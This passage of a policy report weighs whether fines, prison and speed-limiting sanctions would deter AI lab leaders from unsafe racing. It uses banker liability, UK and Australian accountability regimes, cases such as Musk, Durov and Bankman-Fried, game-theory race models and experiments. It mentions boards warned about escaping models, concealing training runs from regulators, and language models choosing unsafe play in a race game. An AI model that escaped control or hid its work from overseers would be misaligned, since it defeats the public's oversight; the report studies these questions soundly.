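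Real bankers behaved as this example predicts. Banks whose managers had married after a new law borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. When a long economic slump began in 1873, their capital and deposits shrank further than those of other banks. The gap was widest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Recently married bankers may also have been younger and less experienced, but inexperience alone would not produce that pattern.

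Koudijs and colleagues also found that bankers with less to lose took longer to recognise losses. Air traffic controllers, however, reportedly filed fewer safety reports after prosecutors took their colleagues to court. These findings are compatible because a banker was already liable for a bad loan before he admitted it, and waiting could increase his eventual loss, whereas a controller's report could itself become evidence against its author. Personal liability may therefore encourage people to disclose problems when delay increases the penalty, and discourage them when staying silent can avoid it.

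This study is the best evidence that personal exposure makes the people who run a firm more careful, but the exposure was financial and didn't depend on a prosecutor. Once a bank failed, creditors could go after what the banker owned without proving what he had been thinking. The bankers also had no reason to think that lending cautiously would let a dangerous rival shape the future. The study therefore shows how personal liability affects managers who care about their fortunes, but not how it affects those willing to give them up.

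### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

The closest modern equivalent is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Britain introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. A parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers avoided blame for the 2008 crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and that no one is accountable unless a particular person is.

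Each senior manager now has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers. Regulators must approve the appointment and can take action against the manager personally. Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors had not used that offence by the end of 2024.

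The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Among respondents, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour. The PRA advised caution about these results because it was surveying firms it regulates. Reid noted in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that about 120 firms took part, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 the regime covered.

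Bank employees, who had less reason to please the regulator, also reported some improvement. In an annual survey by the independent Banking Standards Board, the share who believed their senior leaders take responsibility when things go wrong rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019, though the board was surveying a wider range of staff by then.

If behaviour did improve, frequent punishment was not the cause. The PRA opened investigations into 26 people between January 2016 and late 2020. There are about 7,850 senior management posts under the regime, so a typical manager's chance of being investigated was roughly one in a thousand a year. The cases concluded by then mainly concerned breaches of older standards. In the regime's first four and a half years, firms reported disciplinary action against senior managers to the PRA only 16 times.

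Nagin's research implies that such a small risk of punishment would deter hardly anyone. One explanation for the improvement managers report is that they respond more to the near certainty that supervisors will ask them about a problem than to the small chance of punishment. PRA supervisors increasingly ask firms to name the senior manager responsible for each major risk, and about 70 percent of supervisors said in an internal survey that the regime helped them hold individuals to account. Another is that managers overstate the improvement and have mostly become better at paperwork.

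Interviews support both explanations. Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry. Some described more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others complained of a "cover your back" mentality in which managers "lawyer up" and avoid risk. The interviewees disagreed about whether rare enforcement showed that the regime had failed.

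The interviews are also relevant to the worry that cautious people would refuse to run an AI lab under threat of prison. Personal accountability had put off some candidates, especially for non-executive posts, but the general view was that the regime had little effect on recruitment. Hickman and Brener found no support for reports that candidates were demanding "danger money". Australia has a similar regime for bank executives, and Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* reports little evidence of excessive fear or trouble hiring. The most common complaint there was the burden of documenting reasonable steps. A credible risk of prison could frighten off more people than either regime has.

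Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, evaluated the Australian regime with a survey and 41 interviews in 15 organisations. They concluded that it made senior executives feel more accountable and that greater accountability promoted more diligent behaviour. Their evidence, like most of the British evidence, comes from what people in the industry reported about themselves and their colleagues.

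Britain is now reducing the administrative burden of the Senior Managers & Certification Regime. The regulators published new rules on 22 April 2026 (HM Treasury, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). In a further phase, which depends on legislation, they expect to sharply reduce the number of roles that need advance approval (Financial Conduct Authority, 2026). Senior managers would remain personally accountable.

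An AI version of the regime could make one executive responsible for training runs, another for the security of model weights and a third for reporting incidents. No one could then claim that responsibility for a decision was shared by everybody. The regime should work best on executives with ordinary mixed motives. The British and Australian research does not cover managers who thought they had a duty to break the rules.

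### Five founders with a mission

For people who did claim a higher purpose, there are only individual cases. The table gives five of the best known.

| Founder | Stated purpose | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (Tesla) | Speeding the move to sustainable energy | Civil settlement in 2018: a $20 million fine, three years off Tesla's chair, company review of some of his posts |
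| Pavel Durov (Telegram) | Protecting private communication from governments | Arrest in France in August 2024, a formal criminal investigation and 5 million euros bail |
| Changpeng Zhao (Binance) | "Freedom of money" | Guilty plea in 2023, a $50 million fine and a four-month sentence; presidential pardon in October 2025 |
| He Jiankui (gene-edited babies) | Sparing children from HIV | Three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, imposed in December 2019 |
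| Sam Bankman-Fried (FTX) | Earning as much as possible to give away | 25 years in prison, imposed in March 2024 |

These cases cannot show how often threats work, because people whom the law deters rarely become famous. Suppose 100 founders are tempted to break a law for their cause. The threat of punishment stops 70, the other 30 go ahead, and the authorities catch five, who become the well-known cases. All five ignored the threat, although it deterred most of the founders. The cases are more useful for comparing a person's conduct before and after a sanction, though other things changed at the same time.

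#### Elon Musk

In August 2018 Musk posted on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". He told employees that leaving the stock market would let the company concentrate on its long-term mission, without short sellers who profited from attacking it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued him for misleading investors and asked a court to bar him from running any public company. He settled two days after the SEC sued.

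Musk was less cooperative once his job was no longer under threat. Within a week he mocked the SEC online as the "Shortseller Enrichment Commission". Later that month he replied "Worth it" when someone asked about the post that had cost him $20 million, and in December he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he did not respect the agency. In February 2019 he posted a forecast of Tesla's production that nobody at the company had approved. The SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt, and the two sides agreed on a more detailed list of subjects he needed approval to post about. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the SEC had accused Tesla of failing to enforce the agreement over two more posts, in 2019 and 2020. In January 2025 the SEC sued him again, alleging that he had disclosed his purchases of Twitter shares too late.

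Musk's fine was about a tenth of one percent of his wealth, so it was unlikely to deter him, whatever his motive. He also had a grievance. He said he had settled only because banks would otherwise have cut off Tesla's credit, and in 2023 a jury rejected investors' claims over the same posts. His defiance may have come more from temperament than from a sense of mission. The threat to remove him did get a quick result, and that result is the most relevant here because Musk, who also runs xAI, is the only one of the five who leads a frontier lab.

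#### Pavel Durov

Durov left Russia in 2014 after, by his account, refusing to give the security services data on Ukrainian protesters. In 2018 Russia banned Telegram, his messaging service, because he would not hand over encryption keys. He still refused, and Russia lifted the ban two years later. Telegram advertised that it had disclosed no user data to any government.

In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, at an airport near Paris. Magistrates put him under investigation for several offences, including complicity in running a platform that enabled organised crime, which carries up to 10 years in prison. They released him on bail but ordered him to stay in France. In September Telegram changed its terms so that it could give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal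 requests. Its previous policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects.

Telegram's own figures suggest that its practice changed too. In the first nine months of 2024, it met 14 American requests, affecting 108 users. By the end of the year, about three months after it changed its terms, the total was 900 requests, affecting 2,253 users.

Durov's is the clearest case of a threat of prison changing the behaviour of a founder with a cause, but there are other possible explanations. Durov said that little had changed, because Telegram had been able to disclose data on suspects since 2018 and had already answered thousands of requests from India and Brazil. He attributed an increase in requests from Europe to officials finally using the right channel. Telegram was also becoming a profitable business with bondholders to reassure. And France's demand was easier to meet than Russia's had been, since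 disclosing data on individual suspects leaves other users' messages private.

Durov has kept refusing to weaken Telegram's encryption, and said in April 2025 that the company would rather leave a country than do so. If his account is sincere, the arrest changed his position on matters where he was willing to compromise, but not on his central commitment. An AI leader under the same pressure might accept testing and incident reports but still refuse to stop training.

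#### Changpeng Zhao

Zhao built Binance into the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange and described its mission as increasing the freedom of money. American prosecutors said that he told staff it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" and that he saw ignoring American law as a way to win customers. Binance had weak checks against money laundering and let people in sanctioned countries trade with Americans.

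In November 2023 Changpeng Zhao, the chief executive of Binance, flew from the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, to plead guilty in Seattle. He resigned, and Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept outside monitors. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but the judge gave him four months. The company survived, and he kept most of a fortune worth tens of billions of dollars. His later pardon raises doubt about whether a conviction will last.

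Binance has since spent heavily on compliance, and Zhao said after his release that he did not plan to run it again. The monitors and his plea agreement could explain both, even if his beliefs have not changed. If Zhao had cared only about avoiding prison, he could have stayed in the Emirates instead of coming to court, but becoming a fugitive would have endangered the company. Prosecutors had leverage over him largely because he valued Binance, whether as a mission or as the source of his wealth.

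#### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He said in a video that families needed this technology and that he was willing to take the criticism for them. Chinese guidelines forbade implanting edited embryos, but no criminal statute did so explicitly, so the threat of punishment was vague. A court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It found that he had forged ethical approval and acted in pursuit of fame and profit, which contradicts his account of his motives.

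After his release from prison in 2022, He Jiankui first worked on gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. He conceded he had moved too quickly with his earlier embryo editing but still said he was proud of it. By 2024 he was editing human embryos again, he told the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun*, this time using discarded embryos and promising not to start any pregnancies.

After his release from prison, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui resumed gene-editing research but, as far as anyone knows, has not again implanted edited embryos, the act that sent him to prison. The threat of punishment may have deterred him, because in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. But he had also lost his university post, the health authorities had banned him from reproductive medicine, and he would need doctors willing to break the same law.

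#### Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he wanted to make billions to give them away. On his podcast in 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly, with some caveats. After ten such bets, the expected value of the world would be about 22 percent higher than at the start, but the chance that it still existed would be about 1 in 840.

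Prosecutors showed that Sam Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits to cover the debts and investments of his trading firm, Alameda Research. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fit his utilitarian ethics, which judge an act by its results, and that he was willing to flip a coin over the fate of the world. At sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan cited the coin-flip testimony as evidence of how Bankman-Fried thought about risk.

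Punishment can still deter a person who accepts any bet at favourable odds. Suppose he stakes $10 billion at 51 to 49, for an expected gain of $200 million. If losing also means prison, he should refuse the bet if he would pay more than about $408 million to stay free. A founder who plans to give away billions over his career has another reason to refuse, because prison would end the giving. Bankman-Fried either put the chance of punishment far too low, which more certain punishment could have corrected, or was not calculating at all.

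Sam Bankman-Fried's conduct after his arrest in December 2022 suggests misjudgement or recklessness. While on bail and facing decades in prison, he contacted a potential witness and later gave a reporter some of Caroline Ellison's private writings. His lawyers said he was defending his reputation, but Judge Kaplan concluded that he had probably tried to influence witnesses and jailed him before the trial.

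Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable mission may also have been partly for show. Days after FTX collapsed, a Vox journalist asked him whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He agreed that much of it had been, although he later said he had been venting. If greed and panic explain the fraud, his case is weak evidence about how sanctions affect leaders committed to a cause.

### Breaking the law in order to change it

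Zhao's preference for asking forgiveness is a common business strategy. *Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2018) gives Uber and marijuana companies as examples of firms that push against or break legal limits. Such a company can break a law as a step towards changing it. When Uber's drivers began carrying passengers without taxi licences, Uber paid many of their fines and signed up customers as fast as it could. Those customers then became a political force, and by 2017 most American states had passed laws allowing the service.

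American corporate law formally rejects deliberate lawbreaking as a business strategy. A company may be founded only for lawful purposes. The business judgment rule normally keeps courts from second-guessing directors' honest business decisions, but it does not protect directors who knowingly break the law. Pollman reads these rules as expressing a principle that companies should seek to change laws through lawful democratic means.

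Shareholders can also sue directors under case law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Such a suit can proceed if the directors utterly failed to set up a system for monitoring compliance or consciously ignored the law. Pollman argues in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* that directors should also answer for wilful ignorance and for knowingly inadequate efforts to comply. An AI company's board that received repeated warnings about escaping models could be vulnerable on that ground.

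Pollman concludes that fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors and officers to serve their company loyally, is not an effective way to police corporate disobedience. The shareholders who would have to sue may profit from the violation, and any damages usually go to the company rather than to them. If a lab broke a limit on training and its share price doubled, few investors would sue.

Her account concerns companies that mostly want to make money. *Corporate Civil Disobedience* (2024) considers organisations that deliberately break a law they think unjust. Individuals who do this have traditionally acted openly and accepted the penalty, because they want to persuade the public. Uber instead hid from enforcement in some cities, using a tool called Greyball to show suspected officials a false version of its app.

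That difference offers a test of an AI leader's sincerity. If he really believed that a ban on his next model was unjust, he could announce the training run and defend it in court. He would be hard to deter, but officials would know about the run and could stop it while he made his case. A leader who hid the run while claiming to act for the good of humanity would look more like an ordinary corporate offender, whom a higher risk of detection could still deter.

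## Whether penalties reduce unsafe choices in race models and experiments

None of those five founders was racing a rival whose victory he thought would be a disaster, so their conduct is a poor guide to what sanctions do in a race. Since 2019, The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors have published mathematical models of races in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work. In 2026, he and a colleague reported an experiment in which people played a similar race for money.

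### The race model

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe a race between two developers over many rounds. In each round both choose, at the same time, whether to work safely or unsafely. The rules are:

- Safe work costs c per round, and unsafe work costs nothing.
- A safe developer advances one step per round. An unsafe one advances s steps, where s is greater than 1.
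- The two share a market income of b per round in proportion to their speed.
- The first to complete W steps wins a large prize, B. If they tie, they split it.
- An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out all his earnings. The chance is r if he skipped safety in every round, and proportionally lower if he skipped it in only some.

The developers in the model mostly copy whoever earns more and do not work out the best strategy. The model predicts which strategy spreads through the population.

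In the main example, s is 1.5, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4 and c is 1. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds, and each averages 51 per round, with 50 from the prize and 1 from the market after paying for safety. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes in 67 rounds and averages 152.4 per round if no disaster happens, while the safe one averages 0.6. Two unsafe developers average 77 each, again if no disaster happens.

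If r is 60 percent, a developer who works unsafely against a safe rival earns 61 instead of 152.4, which is still more than the 51 he would earn by working safely. Against an unsafe rival, he earns 31 by working unsafely and 0.6 by working safely. Working unsafely therefore earns more whatever the rival does, but if both developers do it, each earns 31 instead of the 51 they would each earn if both worked safely.

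When the prize is much larger than the market income, two thresholds for r mark where this dilemma begins and ends. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if r is greater than 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent here. Safe work spreads through the population only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone. They call the range below 33 percent, where unsafe work is better for both developers, the innovation zone.

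Adding a developer who starts safely and then copies the rival's last move doesn't change these results, because the unsafe rival wins the prize anyway. This suggests that the threat of retaliation alone won't let conditional racers restrain each other. The dilemma zone grows with more than two developers, since a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

### Taking income and taking speed

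The 2019 model contains a simple penalty. In each round, an unsafe developer has some chance of being caught and losing that round's income. A high chance of detection stops unsafe work in a very long race, where market income matters more than the prize, but has little effect in a short one. At a 60 percent disaster risk, for example, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival would average 61 if never caught and 60 if caught every round, compared with 51 if he worked safely. Even certain punishment fails in this case because it takes away the income but not the prize.

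*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a sanction that slows both the unsafe developer and the safe developer who imposes it. The safe developer might, for example, report a rival's misconduct to the authorities or refuse to share knowledge. If both lose 1.125 steps per round, the paper's formula implies that safe work can displace unsafe work once the disaster risk exceeds about 56 percent, down from 78 percent without the sanction. If punishment stops both developers completely, the threshold falls to 33 percent and the dilemma zone, where safe work is better for the group but unsafe work still prevails, disappears.

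A public regulator can slow an offender without slowing anyone else. Suppose it cuts an unsafe developer's speed by one step per round, starting the round after the first offence. The table gives average payoffs per round, using the values above.

| Pairing | 60% risk, no sanction | 60% risk, sanction | 10% risk, no sanction | 10% risk, sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
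| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 61 | 1 | 137 | 1 |
| Both unsafe | 31 | 11 | 69 | 25 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 1 | 102 | 1 | 102 |

With the sanction, the unsafe developer needs 198 rounds to finish and a safe rival needs 100. Safe work then gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At a 60 percent risk, switching to safe work raises each developer's payoff from 31 to 51. But at a 10 percent risk, two unsafe developers would each have got 69 without the sanction, so the same sanction lowers their payoffs by about a quarter. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

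A sanction that only slows an offender to the normal pace is too weak when a tiny lead decides who wins. If the regulator takes away only half a step, the offender moves at the same speed as a safe developer but keeps the half-step lead from the first round and wins the whole prize. At a 60 percent risk, unsafe work would still spread.

The model includes only the racing developers' payoffs, so "over-regulation" here means a loss to them. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, unsafe work earns the two developers together about 37 more per round than safe work. If a disaster also did more than about 370 of harm to outsiders on the same scale, unsafe work would be worse for society. That threshold is only about five times what one unsafe developer earns when nothing goes wrong, and AI leaders themselves warn of far larger harms. The innovation zone is therefore a weak argument against sanctions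 on frontier labs, though it could be a good one for technologies whose failures mainly hurt their makers.

Han and colleagues also tested rewards that speed up safe developers. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver considerably and sped up the recipient by much more. But rewards caused no over-regulation, so the researchers prefer them when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and prefer sanctions once the risk is clearly high.

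### Punishing only broken commitments

A regulator who doesn't know the disaster risk cannot tell whether a race is in the dilemma zone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting the two developers decide before the race whether to commit to safe work. The commitment binds only if both agree. A developer who commits and then works unsafely is sanctioned with a loss of speed, but one who refuses to commit is not.

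This works because developers who are willing to commit will work unsafely if the other developer refuses. At a 60 percent disaster risk, a developer who refuses therefore ends up in an unsafe race and earns 31, while two who commit and keep their word earn 51 each, minus the small cost of committing. At a 10 percent risk, a refuser earns 69, so both refuse and no one is punished for harmless speed. In the simulations, open refusal is the most common strategy at low risk, and committing and punishing cheats is the most common through the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, most developers work safely without any agreement.

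The results are similar when an institution does the punishing. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares unsafe work under no sanctions, sanctions on all unsafe work, and sanctions only on broken commitments. Only sanctions on broken commitments reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone without also reducing it in the innovation zone. When punishment is weak, however, some developers make commitments and then break them.

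California's SB 53 also penalizes broken commitments, but it lets a developer rewrite them, whereas a developer in the model cannot withdraw once the race begins. The White House Accord includes commitments but no sanctions. Neither gives a lab's rivals a reason to hold back, whereas in the model a developer that refuses to commit faces an unsafe competitor. That threat would be alarming in practice, because it keeps labs in the agreement by making a race between unsafe labs the alternative.

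A committed leader would probably refuse to sign, or would sign only if all the rivals he fears did too. The voluntary scheme then imposes no penalty on him, and the outcome depends on whether he prefers mutual restraint to an open race.

### What a committed leader would do in the model

None of these models includes a leader who races out of conviction. The developers in them copy whoever earns more, and such a leader may not care who earns more. But the payoffs above show what he would do if he only wanted his lab to finish first.

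A penalty on income would never stop an executive whose goal is to win the race, because unsafe work would still win. If the regulator cut his speed by a full step, he would lose to any safe rival, so he would work safely. If it cut his speed by only half a step, he would go back to unsafe work. A sanction deters him only if it makes breaking the rule a bad way to win, however much he fears for himself.

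The deterrent effect depends on the regulator noticing the first offence and slowing every rival. If the regulator cannot sanction an unsafe rival, that rival finishes in 67 rounds, well before a safe lab and before a sanctioned one. The leader would then have a strong reason to hide his unsafe work, since he could keep up only if it went undetected.

The models also assume that the winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which reviews this research, objects that AI development need not work this way and that the models neglect its social context. It suggests that shared safety benchmarks, joint testing or a promise to share exceptional profits could make cooperation worthwhile. If second place were worth more, a weaker sanction would be enough to deter unsafe choices.

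### An experiment with real players

Models of this kind rely on assumptions about how people behave. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. Their main regression covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Participants played companies in two-person races. Safe work moved a company one step and unsafe work moved it 1.5. If both players worked safely, each earned 1 point that round, and if both worked unsafely, each earned 2. When they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2.

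The winner, or both players after a tie, then faced a private risk of losing everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had worked unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 90 percent group who had worked unsafely in half the rounds had a 45 percent chance of losing everything. The loser kept his round earnings and faced no risk, however unsafely he had worked.

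The maximum risk changes which choice earns more points. The table shows expected points for a player who must choose once for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Safe work pays if the chance of a safe rival exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | never |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 68% |
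| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3% |

At 10 percent, the payoffs favor racing whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, they favor safe work if a player trusts the rival enough to work safely too, and at 90 percent hardly any trust is needed. The table doesn't account for the fact that real players could switch between safe and unsafe work from round to round, but a group that responded to the payoffs would have been much more cautious at 90 percent than at 60.

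### Planned tests and later findings

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, meaning that they published them before collecting data so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results. They expected people to work more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by their choice among six gambles, to predict how unsafely they played.

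The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe work 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. The choice of gamble didn't significantly predict anything.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after people did not behave as their original model predicted. That group chose unsafe work 64 percent of the time, more often than the other groups. The difference from each of them was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that adjusted for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. The 10 percent group also played in a later wave that began in November 2024, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. So the evidence that a higher risk reduced unsafe play is weak.

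All the other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. The clearest is that participants were more likely to work unsafely if their opponent had just done so. In the simpler version of the regression, the opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 45 percent chance of working unsafely to 66 percent.

The researchers' preregistered model allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that model, that effect was about half as large in log odds or less, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent imitation could therefore come from some pairs being consistently more reckless than others. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the regression does not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

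The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just worked safely, participants who were ahead were less likely to work unsafely, but this was significant only in the version of the analysis that also accounted for each participant's first choice (p = 0.048). Among participants who had just worked unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimates imply that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to work unsafely.

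The researchers also built an evolutionary model of the experiment, in which players always work safely, always work unsafely, or start one way or the other and then copy their opponent. The model reproduces the overall pattern across the three groups, but only if its players are very erratic and barely respond to payoffs. If they respond strongly to payoffs, it predicts almost no unsafe work at a 90 percent maximum risk, whereas real participants chose unsafe work more than half the time.

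### Language models in the same race

Human experiments on races like this are rare, and the closest follow-up used AI players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same race and extended it to groups of three to five. Even models that worked unsafely about equally often overall differed in how they reacted to risk, to an opponent's choices and to being ahead or behind. Unsafe play did not steadily rise or fall as competitors were added.

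Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Giving the models correct arithmetic or changing the format of their answers could change their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. These exploratory results are not evidence about how human executives would respond to a penalty.

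### What the experiment can show about sanctions

The private risk resembles a sanction in that it falls on the individual, grows with the number of unsafe choices, and can take away all of a player's winnings. In Becker's terms, the experiment varied the certainty of the loss across the three groups and kept its severity the same. If the drop in unsafe play between 10 and 60 percent is real, and further increases have no effect, the result fits van Rooij and Fine's suggestion that punishment deters only above some threshold. But no regulator could promise a 60 percent chance of punishment, so the 10 percent group, where unsafe play was most common, is the most relevant.

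The game differs greatly from an AI race with legal penalties, however. The setback was part of the game, not a punishment for breaking a rule, so players had no reason to feel guilty about it or think it unfair. It never affected players who lost the race, whereas a prosecutor can charge a lab that broke the law and still lost. Players risked only a few pounds, nothing suggested to them that a rival's victory would harm anyone, and an accident could not hurt outsiders. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest liability, monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns as interventions for future experiments but tested none of them.

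The tendency to follow an opponent, if it holds up, is the result most relevant to legislators, because a sanction that stopped one lab from cutting corners would also make its rivals somewhat safer, even if they did not fear the sanction. This tendency would be consistent with conditional racing, but it can't show that any AI leader is a conditional racer.

### Adding a mission to the race

An experimenter could give players a mission by tying real donations to the result. Each participant would first rank a list of charities and political causes. If she won the race, £20 would go to her top-ranked cause, and if her rival won, £20 would go to her lowest-ranked one. Before the race, she would say how much of her own pay she would give up to change where the money goes. That amount would measure m, the value of the mission in the earlier formula.

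The game would also need a rule against unsafe work, with a fine taken from the participant's own pay whether she wins or loses. The experimenter would randomly vary the chance of a fine, whether there is a donation, and whether the rule also binds the rival. The experimenter would interpret the results in the same way as those of the survey of lab employees proposed earlier, but they would show what people did with real money at stake rather than what they said they would do.

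Another group could lose speed instead of money. The race model predicts that losing a full step would make even the most devoted participants work safely, but losing half a step would not. This would directly test whether a stop order can work on people whom a fine does not deter.

Such a study would have to be larger than the 2026 experiment, whose groups in the main regression had between 97 and 136 people. Detecting a difference as large as that between its 10 and 60 percent groups takes roughly 150 people per group, and detecting that a mission changes the size of that difference takes about four times as many. Researchers could first try out the instructions on language models at little cost. Pham and colleagues gave their models short descriptions of each company's executive, some of whom believed that firms could gain only at each other's expense, and an experimenter could add a belief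 that the rival is dangerous. The instructions would still need testing on people, since a £20 donation captures little of what a lab leader thinks is at stake.

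## Whether punishment would come in time and threaten what these leaders value

In the race model, which runs for about a hundred rounds, the regulator slows an unsafe developer one round after its first offence. Courts are much slower. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other and that Chinese developers are usually no more than a year behind. A prosecution that lasts longer than those gaps may end after the developers' positions have changed, or after one of them has won the race.

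### How long cases take

The table compares one order against an AI company with some well-known cases. Times are measured from the offence, or from the date the public or the authorities noticed it.

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Launch, June 2026 | Order restricting access, 12 June 2026 | Days |
| Elon Musk's posts about Tesla | August 2018 | Settlement, September 2018 | Under 2 months |
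| He Jiankui's gene-edited babies | Announcement, November 2018 | Prison sentence, December 2019 | 13 months |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Collapse of FTX, November 2022 | Prison sentence, March 2024 | 16 months |
| Google's contracts for Android phones | EU opens case, April 2015 | Fine, July 2018 | 39 months |
| Schiphol air traffic controllers | Aborted take-off, 1998 | Convictions, 2002 | About 4 years |
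| Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos, a blood-testing company | Press reports, October 2015 | Prison sentence, November 2022 | 7 years |

None of the prison sentences came within 12 months, and both of the quick outcomes came without a trial. These famous cases may not be typical, but cases in a larger sample do not appear to have moved faster. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) found that bribery cases concluded in 2013 had taken a little over seven years on average, up from about two years for cases concluded in 1999.

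Meanwhile, AI is improving quickly. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, a case as fast as Bankman-Fried's would span more than two doublings in software and three in cybersecurity.

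Passing a new law delays punishment further. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to enormously powerful systems in that time.

Delay alone would not make the threat of prison useless. The committed leader in the earlier example would break a rule unless he put his chance of serving a 20-year sentence above 20 percent. If he discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a 16-month wait raises that threshold to about 21 percent, and a seven-year wait raises it to about 28 percent. Delay does more to weaken the threat by leaving time for something to cancel the sentence.

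### Protection, pardons and reimbursement

Suppose this leader thinks he has a 25 percent chance of conviction, which is just enough to deter him. If he also thinks he would have a 30 percent chance of avoiding prison after a conviction, his estimated chance of serving the sentence falls to 17.5 percent, and he breaks the rule.

A leader may expect winning the race to protect him. A government that relies on the most capable lab for its cyber defences has a reason not to punish its chief executive, and if the lab's models are as powerful as he hopes, officials may have little leverage over him by then. But the Trump administration has already acted against a leading lab. After Anthropic tried to restrict military use of its models in early 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says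 Trump administration lifted restrictions*. A federal judge then blocked the restrictions. A leader could conclude that his best protection is to challenge any punishment in court, whether or not his lab is ahead.

A president can pardon federal crimes even before prosecutors bring charges, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974. Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao only after Zhao had served his four-month sentence, but a pardon can also cancel an outstanding penalty. In March 2025 Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, two months after a judge had fined it $100 million. An AI leader on good terms with the White House might therefore be less deterred by the threat of fines on his company or a prison sentence for himself.

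No president can pardon a state crime, so state prosecutors could still charge a leader who relies on the White House for protection. Federal prosecutors have five years to bring most charges, so a breach in 2027 could come to court under the president who takes office in January 2029, unless the outgoing president has already pardoned the leader.

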